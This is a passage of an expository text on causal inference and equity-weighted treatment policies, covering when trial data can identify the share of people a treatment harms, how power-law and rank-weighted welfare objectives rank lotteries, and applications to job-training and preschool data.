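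Some shifts in the shares leave the results in every arm unchanged. If the data determine the difference in risk, these shifts cannot change it either. In the trial example there is only one kind of such shift, which adds equal numbers of helped and harmed people and removes the same number each of people who always succeed and people who never do. With more treatments or outcomes there are many kinds. By a standard result of linear algebra, a list that is unaffected by all of them must be a sum of numbers that each depend on a single potential outcome, which is the additive form.

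The theorem covers lotteries but not the power-law value. Risk is linear in the treatment probability, so the risk of a coin flip is halfway between the risk of treating everyone and the risk of treating no one. At λ = −1 and h = 0.1, the power-law value of the coin flip is 0.48, while the average for the two deterministic policies is about 0.41, so no loss function can reproduce the power-law value.

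For deterministic policies, the power-law value equals a loss that depends only on the outcome of the chosen treatment. Such a loss is additive, so by the theorem a trial determines its value for every lottery too. But for lotteries this loss is a different objective from the power-law value, because it applies the power formula to people's results rather than their chances. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a trial determines the power-law value of every lottery.

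The argument about shifting shares still works for the power-law value if we fix π and treat each person's contribution as a function of her two potential outcomes. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (Koch and Imai, 2026) states the result in this form. It shows that data determine the average of a function exactly when the function splits over all the combinations of potential outcomes we consider possible.

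For some objectives, even deterministic policies fail the test. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study a decision-maker who thinks that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one. Suppose that treating a helped person counts as a gain of 3 and treating a harmed person as a loss of 6. The advantage of treating everybody over treating nobody is then

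3 × 0.1 + (3 − 6) × h = 0.3 − 3h

so treating everybody is better only if h is below 0.1. The term in h vanishes if gains and losses count equally.

### Assumptions that would fix the harmed share

Researchers who need the joint distribution often add an assumption. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), even a randomised trial cannot determine the probability of benefit without "strong, untestable assumptions". In the trial example, different assumptions give very different values of h.

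The most common assumption is that the treatment harms nobody, so h = 0. With only two outcome levels, every objective can then be computed from trial data. The condition with four types no longer restricts anything, because nobody belongs to the type that the treatment harms. But the assumption also removes the conflict that λ is meant to settle. If the treatment helps 10 people in 100 and harms none, everybody should get it at every value of λ.

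If we instead assume that nobody fails both with and without the treatment, h is 0.4. We can't exclude either of the other two types, because the trial data imply that at least 10% of people are helped and at least 10% always succeed. At λ = −1, the best probability of treatment is 1 if nobody is harmed and 0.55 if h is 0.4, and both assumptions fit the trial data equally well.

With three or more outcome levels, assuming that nobody is harmed is no longer enough to determine the joint distribution. With two arms and three levels, there are nine possible types, and excluding harm leaves six. Koch and Imai's second paper shows that data can determine the shares of at most five types in this case.

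For example, let the utilities be 1 for no recovery, 2 for partial recovery and 4 for full recovery. In one pair of people, the treatment moves one person from 1 to 2 and the other from 2 to 4. In another pair, it moves one person from 1 to 4 and leaves the other at 2. Both pairs have utilities 1 and 2 without the treatment and 2 and 4 with it. But at λ = −1, treating each person on a coin flip has a value of 1 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. If we also assume that the treatment raises nobody by more than one level, the second pair is impossible and the joint distribution is point-identified again. That assumption is plausible for a mild drug but less so for a cure.

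Another assumption is that the two potential outcomes are independent, so that how someone would fare without the treatment does not help predict how she would fare with it. In the trial example h is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because half of the people succeed untreated and 40% of those would fail if treated. Independence is hard to believe for most treatments, because a patient in good general health is more likely to recover with or without a drug. People who would succeed untreated should therefore also do better than others when treated, and the true h would then be lower than 0.2.

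Researchers therefore usually assume independence only among people with the same recorded characteristics, and hope that these capture whatever links the two outcomes. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the odds that a treatment improves a person's outcome rather than worsening it. In one of its examples, comparing the two arms as a whole gives odds of 1.12, which favours the treatment, but the odds within individuals are 0.85, which counts against it.

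An analyst can also assume independence without intending to. Ben-Michael's method for estimating bounds includes a smoothing term that favours spread-out joint distributions. With the strongest possible smoothing, the method gives the same value as assuming that the potential outcomes are independent given the characteristics.

A third assumption is that the treatment leaves people's ranks unchanged, so that someone in the top 10% without the treatment would also be in the top 10% with it. In the trial example, the top 50% would succeed untreated and the top 60% would succeed treated, so nobody is harmed and h is 0. When outcomes have more than two levels, a treatment that keeps ranks unchanged can still harm someone. If three people would score 2, 4 and 6 untreated and 1, 5 and 9 treated, the lowest scorer loses a point. The assumption may be reasonable for a tutoring programme that helps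 strong and weak pupils alike, but it would be wrong for one that lets weak pupils overtake strong ones.

Each of these assumptions corresponds to a degree of association between the two outcomes, from strongly positive to strongly negative. If ρ is the correlation between success without the treatment and success with it, then h is about 0.2 − 0.245ρ in the trial example, and treating everybody beats the coin flip at λ = −1 only if ρ is above 0.68. Someone who knows the disease well might be willing to judge whether ρ is that high. For continuous outcomes, Wu and Wang note that a measure of association alone does not determine the joint distribution, and they warn that the conditions that would determine it may be too restrictive in practice.

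### What a trial can refute

A larger trial would not help us choose between these assumptions. It would estimate the two success rates more precisely, but every h from 0 to 0.4 implies the same two rates.

A trial can still refute an assumption. If the treatment harms nobody, it cannot lower the success rate in any group of people. Suppose that a blood test divides the patients in the trial example into two groups of equal size:

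| Blood test | Success untreated | Success treated |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 90% | 80% |
| Poor result | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% |

The treatment lowers the success rate among patients with a good result, so it must harm at least 10% of them. This harm could not be detected from the two overall rates. If the rates had been 50% and 60% in both groups, the assumption would have passed the check, but up to 40% of patients could still have been harmed.

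A crossover trial comes closest to showing both potential outcomes, because it gives each person the treatment in one period and withholds it in another. This works reasonably well for a drug that relieves a chronic condition for a few hours. But it assumes that the person's condition does not change between the periods and that the first period has no lasting effect. It does not work if the outcome is death or a permanent cure.

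### How good predictors narrow the range

The blood test also narrows the range of h without further assumptions. Within a group, let p₀ be the success rate without the treatment and p₁ the rate with it. The share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁, because a harmed person must succeed untreated and fail treated. Kallus shows that averaging these limits over the groups gives the narrowest range the data allow. Liang and Wu credit the version that does not use characteristics to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

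Between 10% and 20% of patients with a good blood test are harmed, as are between 0 and 10% of those with a poor one. Overall, h is between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with between 0 and 0.4 before. Because this whole range is above 1/30, a coin flip for everyone is now certainly better at λ = −1 than treating everybody.

The test also changes what each assumption implies.

| Assumption | h without the blood test | h with the blood test |
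|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Nobody harmed | 0 | refuted |
| Unchanged ranks, within each group | 0 | 0.05 |
| Independence, within each group | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Assuming independence given the characteristics gives a different answer when they include the blood test, so it is a different assumption for each set of characteristics.

Groups that differ can also make other assumptions possible. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) determines the joint distribution from one trial by adding two assumptions about a characteristic that people have before treatment. In our example, it would be enough to assume that the blood test tells us nothing more about the treated outcome once we know the untreated one. Let s be the chance that a person succeeds if treated, given that she would succeed untreated, and let t be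 the same chance for a person who would fail untreated. The two groups give

0.9s + 0.1t = 0.8

0.1s + 0.9t = 0.4

so s = 0.85 and t = 0.35. Half of all patients would succeed untreated, and the treatment harms 15% of them, so h is 0.075. With a third group there would be three equations for two unknowns, and a mismatch would refute the assumption. Agreement would not prove it.

Adding characteristics never widens the range, but it may not narrow it. If men and women both have success rates of 50% without treatment and 60% with it, dividing patients by sex leaves h between 0 and 0.4. Useful characteristics predict outcomes well. The range shrinks to a single point only if, in every group, everyone has the same outcome in at least one of the two arms. For example, if a disease always kills without treatment, h is zero because treatment cannot make anyone's outcome worse.

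A good predictor also lets the hospital use better deterministic policies, whose value the trial determines exactly. Treating only the patients with a poor blood test gives a success rate of 65% and a value of 0.4875 at λ = −1, compared with a value of 0.45 for treating everybody. A coin flip for everyone would be better still if h is above about 0.117, but we cannot determine from the blood test whether it is.

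## Applying the formula to chances or to results

The power-law value of a lottery depends on the share of people harmed because Ben-Michael's definition fixes a person's two potential outcomes and averages her utility over the lottery before applying the power. We could instead apply the power to the result each person ends up with, or to the result predicted from her recorded characteristics. The two arms of a trial are enough to estimate either alternative.

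### Three readings of a person's utility

Let g(m) be the contribution of a person with utility m to the power-law value. Both readings average g over the population, but they apply it to different quantities.

The fixed-type reading is the one we have used so far. It assumes that each person already is helped, harmed or unaffected, and averages only over the lottery:

E[ g( (1 − π) u(Y(0)) + π u(Y(1)) ) ]

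Both of a person's potential outcomes are inside g, so the value depends on the joint distribution.

The results reading applies the power to the utility each person ends up with. With probability 1 − π that is her untreated outcome and with probability π her treated one, so the value is

E[ (1 − π) g(u(Y(0))) + π g(u(Y(1))) ]

Each term contains only one potential outcome, so one arm of the trial gives its average.

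The prediction reading first averages out everything that the recorded characteristics X do not predict. If u₀(X) and u₁(X) are the average utilities of people with characteristics X in the untreated and treated arms, the value is

E[ g( (1 − π) u₀(X) + π u₁(X) ) ]

The table gives the three values in the trial example at λ = −1.

| Reading | Treat nobody | Treat a random half | Treat everybody |
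|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-type | 0.375 | 0.435 + 0.45h | 0.45 |
| Results | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.45 |
| Prediction | 0.6 | 0.623 | 0.643 |

Under the results reading, the value is the success rate times g(4), which is (0.5 + 0.1π) g(4). This rises with π because g(4) is positive at every λ. Under the prediction reading, every patient has a predicted utility of 2.5 + 0.3π, and g(2.5 + 0.3π) also rises with π at every λ. Treating everybody is therefore best under both readings, whatever λ and h are.

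When λ < 1, averaging before applying the power in g gives a value at least as high as averaging afterwards. The fixed-type value of a lottery lies between the other two because it averages over the lottery, but not over the types, before applying the power. At λ = 1, all three readings give the same ranking of policies.

The parameter λ matters less under the two alternatives. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the results reading amounts to counting successes, so λ can matter only if there are intermediate outcomes. Suppose a steady drug gives every patient a partial recovery, with utility 2, while an all-or-nothing drug gives half of them a full recovery (4) and the rest none (1). The all-or-nothing drug has the higher average utility, 2.5. Under the results reading, the all-or-nothing drug is better when λ is above 0, the two drugs tie at λ = 0, and the steady drug is better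 when λ is negative. Under the prediction reading, the all-or-nothing drug is better at every λ.

If there is enough treatment for everyone, each group gets whichever option has the higher average utility under the prediction reading, so the recommended policy is always the utilitarian one. Under this reading, λ matters only when groups compete for treatment. Suppose a clinic can treat only one of two equally large groups, and the drug would raise the success rate from 60% to 90% among younger patients and from 10% to 30% among older ones. The results reading favours the younger patients at every λ, because 30 extra successes per 100 patients are more than 20. Under the prediction reading, if a success has utility 4 and a failure has utility 1, treatment would raise the younger patients' average utility from 2.8 to 3.7 and the older patients' from 1.3 to 1.9. The younger patients get the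 drug at λ = 1, where the larger absolute gain counts for more, but the older patients get it at λ = 0, where proportional gains are compared and theirs is 46% against 32%.

A drawback of the prediction reading is that a policy's value depends on what the hospital records. At λ = −1, adding the earlier blood test to the records lowers the value of treating everybody from 0.643 to 0.626, although no patient's treatment or result changes. If the records predicted everyone's potential outcomes perfectly, the prediction reading would be the same as the fixed-type reading.

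### Diamond's coin toss

The best argument for caring about chances as well as results comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who objected to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in 1967. Ann and Bob both want a good that only one of them can have. If we give it to Ann, she has utility 4 and Bob has 1. If we toss a coin, one of them will have 4 and the other 1. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, society must be indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

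When λ is below 1, a coin toss has a higher value than either of its results under the fixed-type reading, which fits Diamond's view that the toss is better. Under the results reading, the toss and its results have the same value.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a lottery has no moral value in itself, though it may be useful for preventing favouritism. Chance has already distributed talents and advantages at birth, and he did not see why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than that.

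John Broome accepts that Bob has a complaint but counts it as part of Bob's welfare. If Bob never had a chance, he has been treated unfairly as well as going without the good, so his utility is lower than 1, say 0.8. Total utility is then 4.8 with the gift to Ann and 5 with the toss, so a utilitarian can prefer the toss without breaking any of Harsanyi's assumptions.

These arguments do not apply well to a treatment that helps some people and harms others who look just like them. The treatment in the trial example is not scarce, so treating everybody ignores nobody's claim, and Broome's unfairness does not arise. Harsanyi's natural lottery fits the case better. If a gene determines whom the treatment harms, the patients who have it got it by chance long ago, and neither they nor their doctors know who has it.

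The patients' own wishes also count against the lottery. As far as anyone can tell, each patient has a 60% chance of success with the treatment and a 55% chance if a coin flip decides whether they get it, so every patient would choose the treatment. Yet the policy recommended under the fixed-type reading at λ = −1 and h = 0.1 gives each of them only a 64% chance of getting it. That policy follows the preferences patients would have if they knew their types, but then they would not need a lottery, because they could accept or refuse the treatment themselves.

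A defender can answer that the ten harmed people are real even though nobody can name them, and that under universal treatment their chance of success is zero. This reply depends on the treatment being certain to harm those particular people, a claim that Gelman and Mikhaeil dispute below.

### Dominance and consistency over time

Suppose the hospital tosses a single coin for the whole population, and treats everybody if it lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. Each person's expected utility is the same as with separate tosses, so the fixed-type value at λ = −1 and h = 0.1 is still 0.48. But the resulting value is 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.375 if it lands tails. The fixed-type reading thus ranks the toss above treating everybody, although neither outcome of the toss is better than treating everybody.

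The economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in a 2010 article, *Assessing Risky Social Situations*, that if one option will turn out at least as well as another whatever happens, we should never rank the other higher just because we don't know what will happen. Economists call this principle dominance.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who defends giving priority to the worse off, also objects that such a ranking is inconsistent over time. If the coin lands heads, the hospital is about to treat everybody, which is worth 0.45, but another toss would be worth 0.48. By this ranking, the hospital should toss again, and it would have the same reason to do so after that.

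The economist Mark Machina answered objections of this kind in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses cannot demand another toss, because he has already had his chance. A hospital could reason in the same way, but it would have to add past chances to the power-law formula, which includes only the chances that people still have. Machina's reply also does not answer the dominance objection.

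The prediction reading faces both objections when two groups with similar prospects compete for a scarce drug, because it too can rank a coin toss between them above giving the drug to either group. The results reading avoids both objections, but it can conflict with every patient's preference. If the patients' utilities reflect their attitudes to risk, they all prefer the all-or-nothing drug, with an expected utility of 2.5, to the steady drug, with 2. At λ = −1 the results reading still selects the steady drug, because that drug leaves no patient with a utility of 1. Adler accepts this conflict with the patients' preferences.

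Fleurbaey proposes calculating the equally distributed equivalent of each possible final distribution and then taking the expected value of these equivalents. Suppose the all-or-nothing drug is equally likely to work for everybody or for nobody. There is no inequality either way, so the expected value is 2.5 and the drug beats the steady one. If the all-or-nothing drug is instead certain to work for exactly half the patients, the equally distributed equivalent at λ = −1 is 1.6, and the steady drug is better. The rule follows people's own attitudes to risk when they share the same fate, and matches the results reading when we know the final distribution in advance.

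In the trial example, this rule gives 1.82 for treating everybody, 1.60 for treating nobody and 1.71 for the single toss. Like the results reading, it recommends treating everybody without requiring us to know h.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, doubt that a person's type is always a fact about her. They argue against the proposal by Ben-Michael and colleagues, among others, to count harming a patient as worse than failing to help one, but their example is also a problem for the fixed-type reading.

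You must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The old gun kills with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7, so you should obviously switch. But suppose that we fix what each gun would do to you and that the two results are independent. The new gun would then save you from the old one with probability 6/42 and kill you when the old one would not have with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts as a loss of 1 and a life saved as a gain of 0.5, switching is worth

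0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and you should keep the gun that is more likely to kill you.

The fixed-type reading makes a similar mistake even without any special weight on harm. If survival has utility 4 and death has utility 1, then at λ = −1 it recommends choosing the new gun with a probability of only 0.54, while the results and prediction readings both recommend always choosing it.

Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by making each person's potential outcomes random. The spin of the cylinder is part of the treatment, so everybody has a 5/6 chance of surviving the old gun and a 6/7 chance of surviving the new one. Averaging over the spin before comparing the guns gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive, so you should switch.

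They accept the asymmetric weights when patients really do belong to different types. Suppose the current antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the sixth of the population who have a certain gene, and a new antidote fails in the seventh who have a different, unrelated gene. The numbers are the same as in roulette, but switching would now kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. The prediction reading is the right one for roulette, while the fixed-type reading may be right for the snakebite. The two cases can't be distinguished by a trial, because the survival rates in its arms would be 5/6 and 6/7 in both.

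Even if each person's outcome is already determined, that doesn't settle whether to apply the formula to chances or to results. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed under either option, but nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups, so the company could reasonably treat the losses as random. In practice, a problem may involve both fixed differences and chance. For example, some headaches may be migraines that never respond to a drug, while others respond with a certain probability. An analyst would then hold the kind of headache fixed and average over the remaining variation.

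Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that if a causal model includes every real cause of an outcome, nothing is left that could link a person's two potential outcomes, so any remaining randomness in them must be independent. In the trial example, h would then be 0.2, provided that no unrecorded cause affected success. Beckers thinks we can show that a model is complete mainly for systems we have built ourselves, such as computer programs, which excludes most of medicine. Even with a complete model, h would describe chance rather than a hidden group of people, and the roulette objection to the fixed-type reading would still apply.

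### Coherence on a larger space of outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil also claim that utilities depending on unrealised outcomes violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking lotteries by expected utility. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is only what happened to the patient, the axioms can fail. If it also includes what would have happened under the other treatment, a ranking by expected utility satisfies all of them.

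They also argue that the preference in the roulette example can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose a judge can release arrested people or require cash bail, and 5/6 would avoid rearrest if released, compared with 6/7 under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of people and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks that harm caused by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent may prefer release, even though slightly more people would be rearrested.

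Koch and colleagues find three problems with averaging over stochastic potential outcomes first:

- There are many ways to extend a utility function from certain outcomes to probabilities. Two formulas that agree whenever each person's survival is certain can disagree about roulette, where one gives +0.5 for switching and the other −1/21.
- With two options, the extended utility generally recommends the same choice as an ordinary one, so the extra weight on harm has no effect. In roulette, you switch whenever the new gun is safer.
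- The extended utility can violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change their order. It ranks treating a population that the treatment would save above treating one that it would kill. But if we replace 60% of the first population with people whom the treatment would kill, it ranks the two equally.

Expected utility cannot rank a mixture of two options above both of them, however much detail we add to the outcomes. The fixed-type reading ranks the single toss for the whole population above both options, so the theorem does not support that reading. The preference would satisfy the axioms only if the outcomes also included the chances people had, as in Broome's account of unfairness. Even then, the theorem would show only that the preference is consistent, not that anyone should have it.

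In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different objection, that comparing treatments by how many people they harm can produce a circular ranking. They imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes and their utilities | Average | Value at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep the latent infection (4) | 3.5 | 0.625 |
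| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 | 0.650 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) | 3.5 | 0.694 |

Suppose we switch treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so we would switch back to no treatment. Koch and colleagues respond that we can avoid this cycle by evaluating all three treatments together, although how two treatments rank may then depend on whether the third is available.

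The power-law value avoids this problem because it gives each treatment a number, and a ranking by number cannot be circular. At λ = −1, weak antibiotics rank first and giving no treatment ranks last.

### Mueller and Pearl against Dawid and Senn

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions should take patients' response types into account, and that ordinary records can help reveal them. A drug with no average effect on survival may neither save nor kill anyone, or it may kill as many people as it saves. A patient who wants it only for temporary pain relief would care a great deal which is true.

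In the main example, a trial finds that 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. A survey finds that 70% of men choose to take the drug, and that 70% of men recover whether they take it or not. So 49% of all men take the drug and recover (0.7 × 0.7). But in the trial, only 49% of men recover even if all of them get the drug, so none of the men who would avoid it can recover with it. Similarly, 21% of all men avoid the drug and recover, which matches the trial's recovery rate without it, so none of the men who would take the drug can recover without it. The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%. Women have the same trial results, but their survey results imply that the drug helps 28% of them and harms none.

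Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They regard types as meaningful only if the world is fully deterministic, and think that a doctor needs only the recovery rates for patients like the one in front of her. Their main objection is ethical. Suppose she treats a man only if his chance of benefit is more than three times his chance of harm. Men have a 49% chance of benefit and a 21% chance of harm, so she treats none of them, and 21% recover when 49% would have recovered with treatment.

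The same criticism applies to the fixed-type reading. At λ = −1, that reading would give each man a 67% chance of getting the drug, and about 40% of men would recover. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), who say they promote neither side, add in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that almost no patient ever learns her type. A hospital therefore could not check from its patients' results how well its policy had done by such a standard.

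Both sides could do better by asking each man whether he wants the drug. If the doctor treats only the men who do, 70% of all men recover, and nothing would have helped the rest. All three readings recommend this policy at every λ. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that if trial and survey data together show that a treatment harms somebody, then its average effect must be harmful either among people who would choose it or among people who would not. We can therefore find the harm by comparing averages within each group, without referring to types.

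The method assumes that the people in the trial and the people in the survey are alike, and Dawid and Senn think this is rarely true. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs made up of two trials with nearly identical designs. The patients in the two trials differed in important ways from the start, and results differed even among those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants which treatment they would choose before assigning them at random, so that the trial itself gives the average effect in each preference group.

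## Inequality-averse objectives that trial data determine

If a hospital applies the power formula to people's outcomes rather than their chances, finding the best policy is barely harder than finding the one with the best average outcome.

### When λ can change the choice

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the results reading just counts successes, so λ cannot change whom the hospital treats.

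This is possible with three outcome levels. Suppose every patient has utility 4 without the treatment, while with it a third end up at 1 and two thirds at 9.

| λ | Value if nobody is treated | Value if everybody is treated | Equally distributed equivalent, untreated | Equally distributed equivalent, treated | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.33 | 4 | 6.33 | Treat |
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 4 | 4.33 | Treat |
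| −1 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 4 | 2.45 | Do not treat |

The choice changes at a λ of about −0.14.

Because everyone in this example has the same untreated outcome, the trial also shows how many people the treatment harms: the third who fall to 1. It helps the rest. We can therefore work out which policy is best under Ben-Michael's original formula. At λ = −1, that policy gives each patient a 32% chance of treatment, so people the treatment would harm have an expected utility of 3.05 and those it would help have 5.58. If we instead apply the formula to actual outcomes, treating nobody is better, because it scores 0.75 while the lottery scores about 0.70 and treating everyone scores 0.59.

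### Transform each outcome, then average

The recipe has three steps:

1. Settle the utility of each outcome and the value of λ before looking at the results.
2. Replace each participant's outcome with (u^λ − 1)/λ.
3. In each group of patients, average the new numbers in each arm, and treat the group if the treated average is higher.

At λ = −1 the utilities 1, 4 and 9 become 0, 0.75 and 0.89. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups, and the treatment leaves 1 in 12 patients at utility 1 in the first group and 7 in 12 in the second, with the rest at 9. The average transformed utility with treatment is then 0.81 in the first group and 0.37 in the second, compared with 0.75 without treatment, so the hospital should treat only the first group. It should do the same at λ = 0. At λ = 1 it should treat both groups, because their average utilities with treatment are 8.33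 and 4.33, and both exceed the untreated utility of 4.

Economists call the third step a conditional empirical success rule. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) reviews its history since Charles Manski's work in 2004 and describes its main trade-off. Finer groups let the policy fit patients better but leave fewer participants in each group, so the rule more often picks the wrong treatment by chance. Many researchers therefore choose the best rule from a limited class, such as rules with one cutoff for age. To estimate a rule's value, they take the participants who happened to get what the rule would have given them and weight each by one over the probability of getting it. If a trial treats two thirds of its participants, each treated person counts 1.5 times and each untreated person three times.

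Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, point out that existing methods for maximising an average still work when the transformed outcome replaces the original. For this reason, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, call the extension to transformed outcomes "only superficial".

In a finite trial, however, a low λ makes the estimate depend on a few very bad outcomes. At λ = −1, no outcome can contribute more than 1, but a participant with utility 0.01 contributes −99. In an arm of 1,000 people, that participant lowers the average by about 0.1. A person with no earnings would make the average minus infinity, which is a serious problem for studies of job training.

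### Weights that depend on rank

Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid the problem by weighting people according to their rank. Let Q(τ) be the outcome of the person at rank τ, where 0 is the worst off and 1 the best off. Their objective is

W = ∫ Q(τ) ω(τ) dτ, with ω(τ) = (k − 1)(1 − τ)^(k−2)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. These are the Gini rules from the discussion of axioms, with k = δ + 1. At k = 2 every rank has the same weight and W is the average. At k = 3, W is the average times one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality. A trial determines W for every policy, because the outcomes under a policy are a mixture of the outcomes in the two arms, and W depends only on how outcomes are distributed.

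In the three-outcome example, everybody who gets the treatment has at least 1, and two thirds have 8 more, which gives

W = 1 + 8 × (2/3)^(k−1)

Treating everybody scores 4.56 at k = 3 and 3.37 at k = 4, so the hospital should treat at k = 3 but not at k = 4. A coin flip for each patient scores 3.64 at k = 3, which is worse than treating everybody or treating nobody (4). Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that for every lottery there is a deterministic rule that does at least as well, though this may fail if the treatment is scarce. Ben-Michael's formula, by contrast, often favours lotteries.

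They tested the method on the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, an American experiment that offered training and job-search help to a random two thirds of its disadvantaged applicants. The data cover 9,223 adults' earnings over the following 30 months. A rule in their main class has one cutoff for years of education and another for earnings in the year before the programme. The table gives each rule's result by three standards, all as equally distributed equivalents.

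| Rule chosen to maximise | Share offered training | Average earnings | Value at k = 3 | Value at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 95% | $16,646 | $7,490 | $1,807 |
| Value at k = 3 | 80% | $16,462 | $7,522 | $1,828 |
| Value at k = 6 | 52% | $16,153 | $7,388 | $1,835 |

The rules for k = 3 and k = 6 concentrate treatment on people with the lowest previous earnings. Compared with the average-maximising rule, the k = 3 rule lowers average earnings by $184 and raises welfare by $32 as measured by the k = 3 objective. It lowers earnings in roughly the top fifth of the distribution and raises them mainly between the 40th and 80th percentiles rather than among the poorest.

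Kitagawa and Tetenov also bound the regret, here the average shortfall from the best rule in the class. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, so quadrupling the trial's size halves the bound. No method can guarantee a faster rate. The bound is proportional to k − 1, the weight on the lowest rank, so it is 2.5 times as large at k = 6 as at k = 3.

The rank weights break independence of unconcerned people, so people whom the treatment doesn't affect can change real decisions. At k = 4 the hospital in the example should not treat. If we add an equal number of people who have utility 10 whatever the hospital does, treating nobody scores 4.75 and treating everybody 5.75, so the hospital should treat. Under the power recipe these people would cancel out of the comparison. Kitagawa and Tetenov accept that a government concerned about national inequality would have to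 include the earnings of everyone outside the experiment.

### The worst-off share

*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) maximises the average outcome of the worst-off share α of the population. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the lowest outcome. In the three-outcome example, the worst-off half of treated patients average 3.67, and the treatment is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.53.

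The number α is easier to explain to a committee than λ or k, but the rule is crude because it gives everyone below the cutoff the same weight and everyone above it none. If the worst-off group has utilities 1, 3 and 5, a transfer that makes them all 3 leaves the objective unchanged. The rule therefore meets the Pigou-Dalton principle only in its weak form. The strict form requires every equalizing transfer to be an improvement, but under this rule only transfers across the cutoff are. The rule also breaks the Pareto condition, since gains above the cutoff don't count.

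The worst-off average is also the lowest average that any subgroup making up at least a share α of the population could have. A policy that does well by this standard offers some protection if the patients it will serve differ from those in the trial, which may appeal to a cautious hospital. However, a small α makes the policy harder to estimate because only a fraction of the data provides much information about the worst off.

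Fan and colleagues used the same 9,223 adults from the JTPA study. In one of their policy classes, a person gets training if a score based on previous earnings, years of education, and the square and cube of those years is above zero. The best rule in this class trains 95% of people at α = 1 and 33% at α = 0.25. Over 30 months, the second rule raises the average earnings of the bottom quarter from $455 to $546 and lowers the overall average from $16,678 to $15,816.

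Fan and colleagues advise policymakers who want more equality to choose a small α, because the overall average falls by only about 5%, while the bottom quarter would lose about 17% under the average-maximising rule. But in dollars, the other three quarters lose about $39 for each dollar the bottom quarter gains. The bottom quarter's $91 gain is also uncertain, since the standard errors of the two estimates are $51 and $39.

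### Gini, opportunity and mobility

Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, asks which children should go to preschool. He uses data on 2,971 people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, including their average yearly earnings between the ages of 25 and 35. Preschool was not randomly assigned, so he assumes that attendance is unrelated to potential earnings after accounting for sex, race, year of birth and family background. On that assumption, preschool raises earnings by $4,622 a year on average but lowers them for some children of highly educated mothers.

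His policies are decision trees with two levels of yes-or-no questions about parental income and the mother's education. The tree that maximises the average outcome sends 84% of children to preschool. If parental income is below the 40th percentile, a child goes only if the mother has less than 13 years of education, and above that income the limit is 16 years. The tree that maximises the Gini objective (k = 3) uses the same education limits but divides families at the 20th percentile of income and sends 87% of children.

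Preschool is estimated to lower the extra children's earnings on average. Average earnings fall from $39,727 to $39,383, and the Gini coefficient from 0.392 to 0.386. The Gini objective cannot rise if the whole distribution of earnings shifts down, so if the estimates are right, preschool must raise the lower earnings in this group while reducing the higher ones by more.

Terschuur also considers inequality of opportunity, the part of inequality that circumstances such as parental income can predict. He applies the Gini formula to predicted earnings, much as the power formula applies to predicted utility under the prediction reading. In his data, the best tree for this objective is also the best tree for average earnings.

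His mobility objective, by contrast, gives no weight to average earnings. Its only aim is to remove the association between having richer parents and earning more, measured by how often the person with richer parents in a random pair also earns more. The best tree sends only half of the children to preschool, excluding some who would benefit and including some who would be worse off. It lowers the measure of association from 0.15 to 0.086, at a cost of $3,776 in average yearly earnings.

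### Dividing the average by the spread

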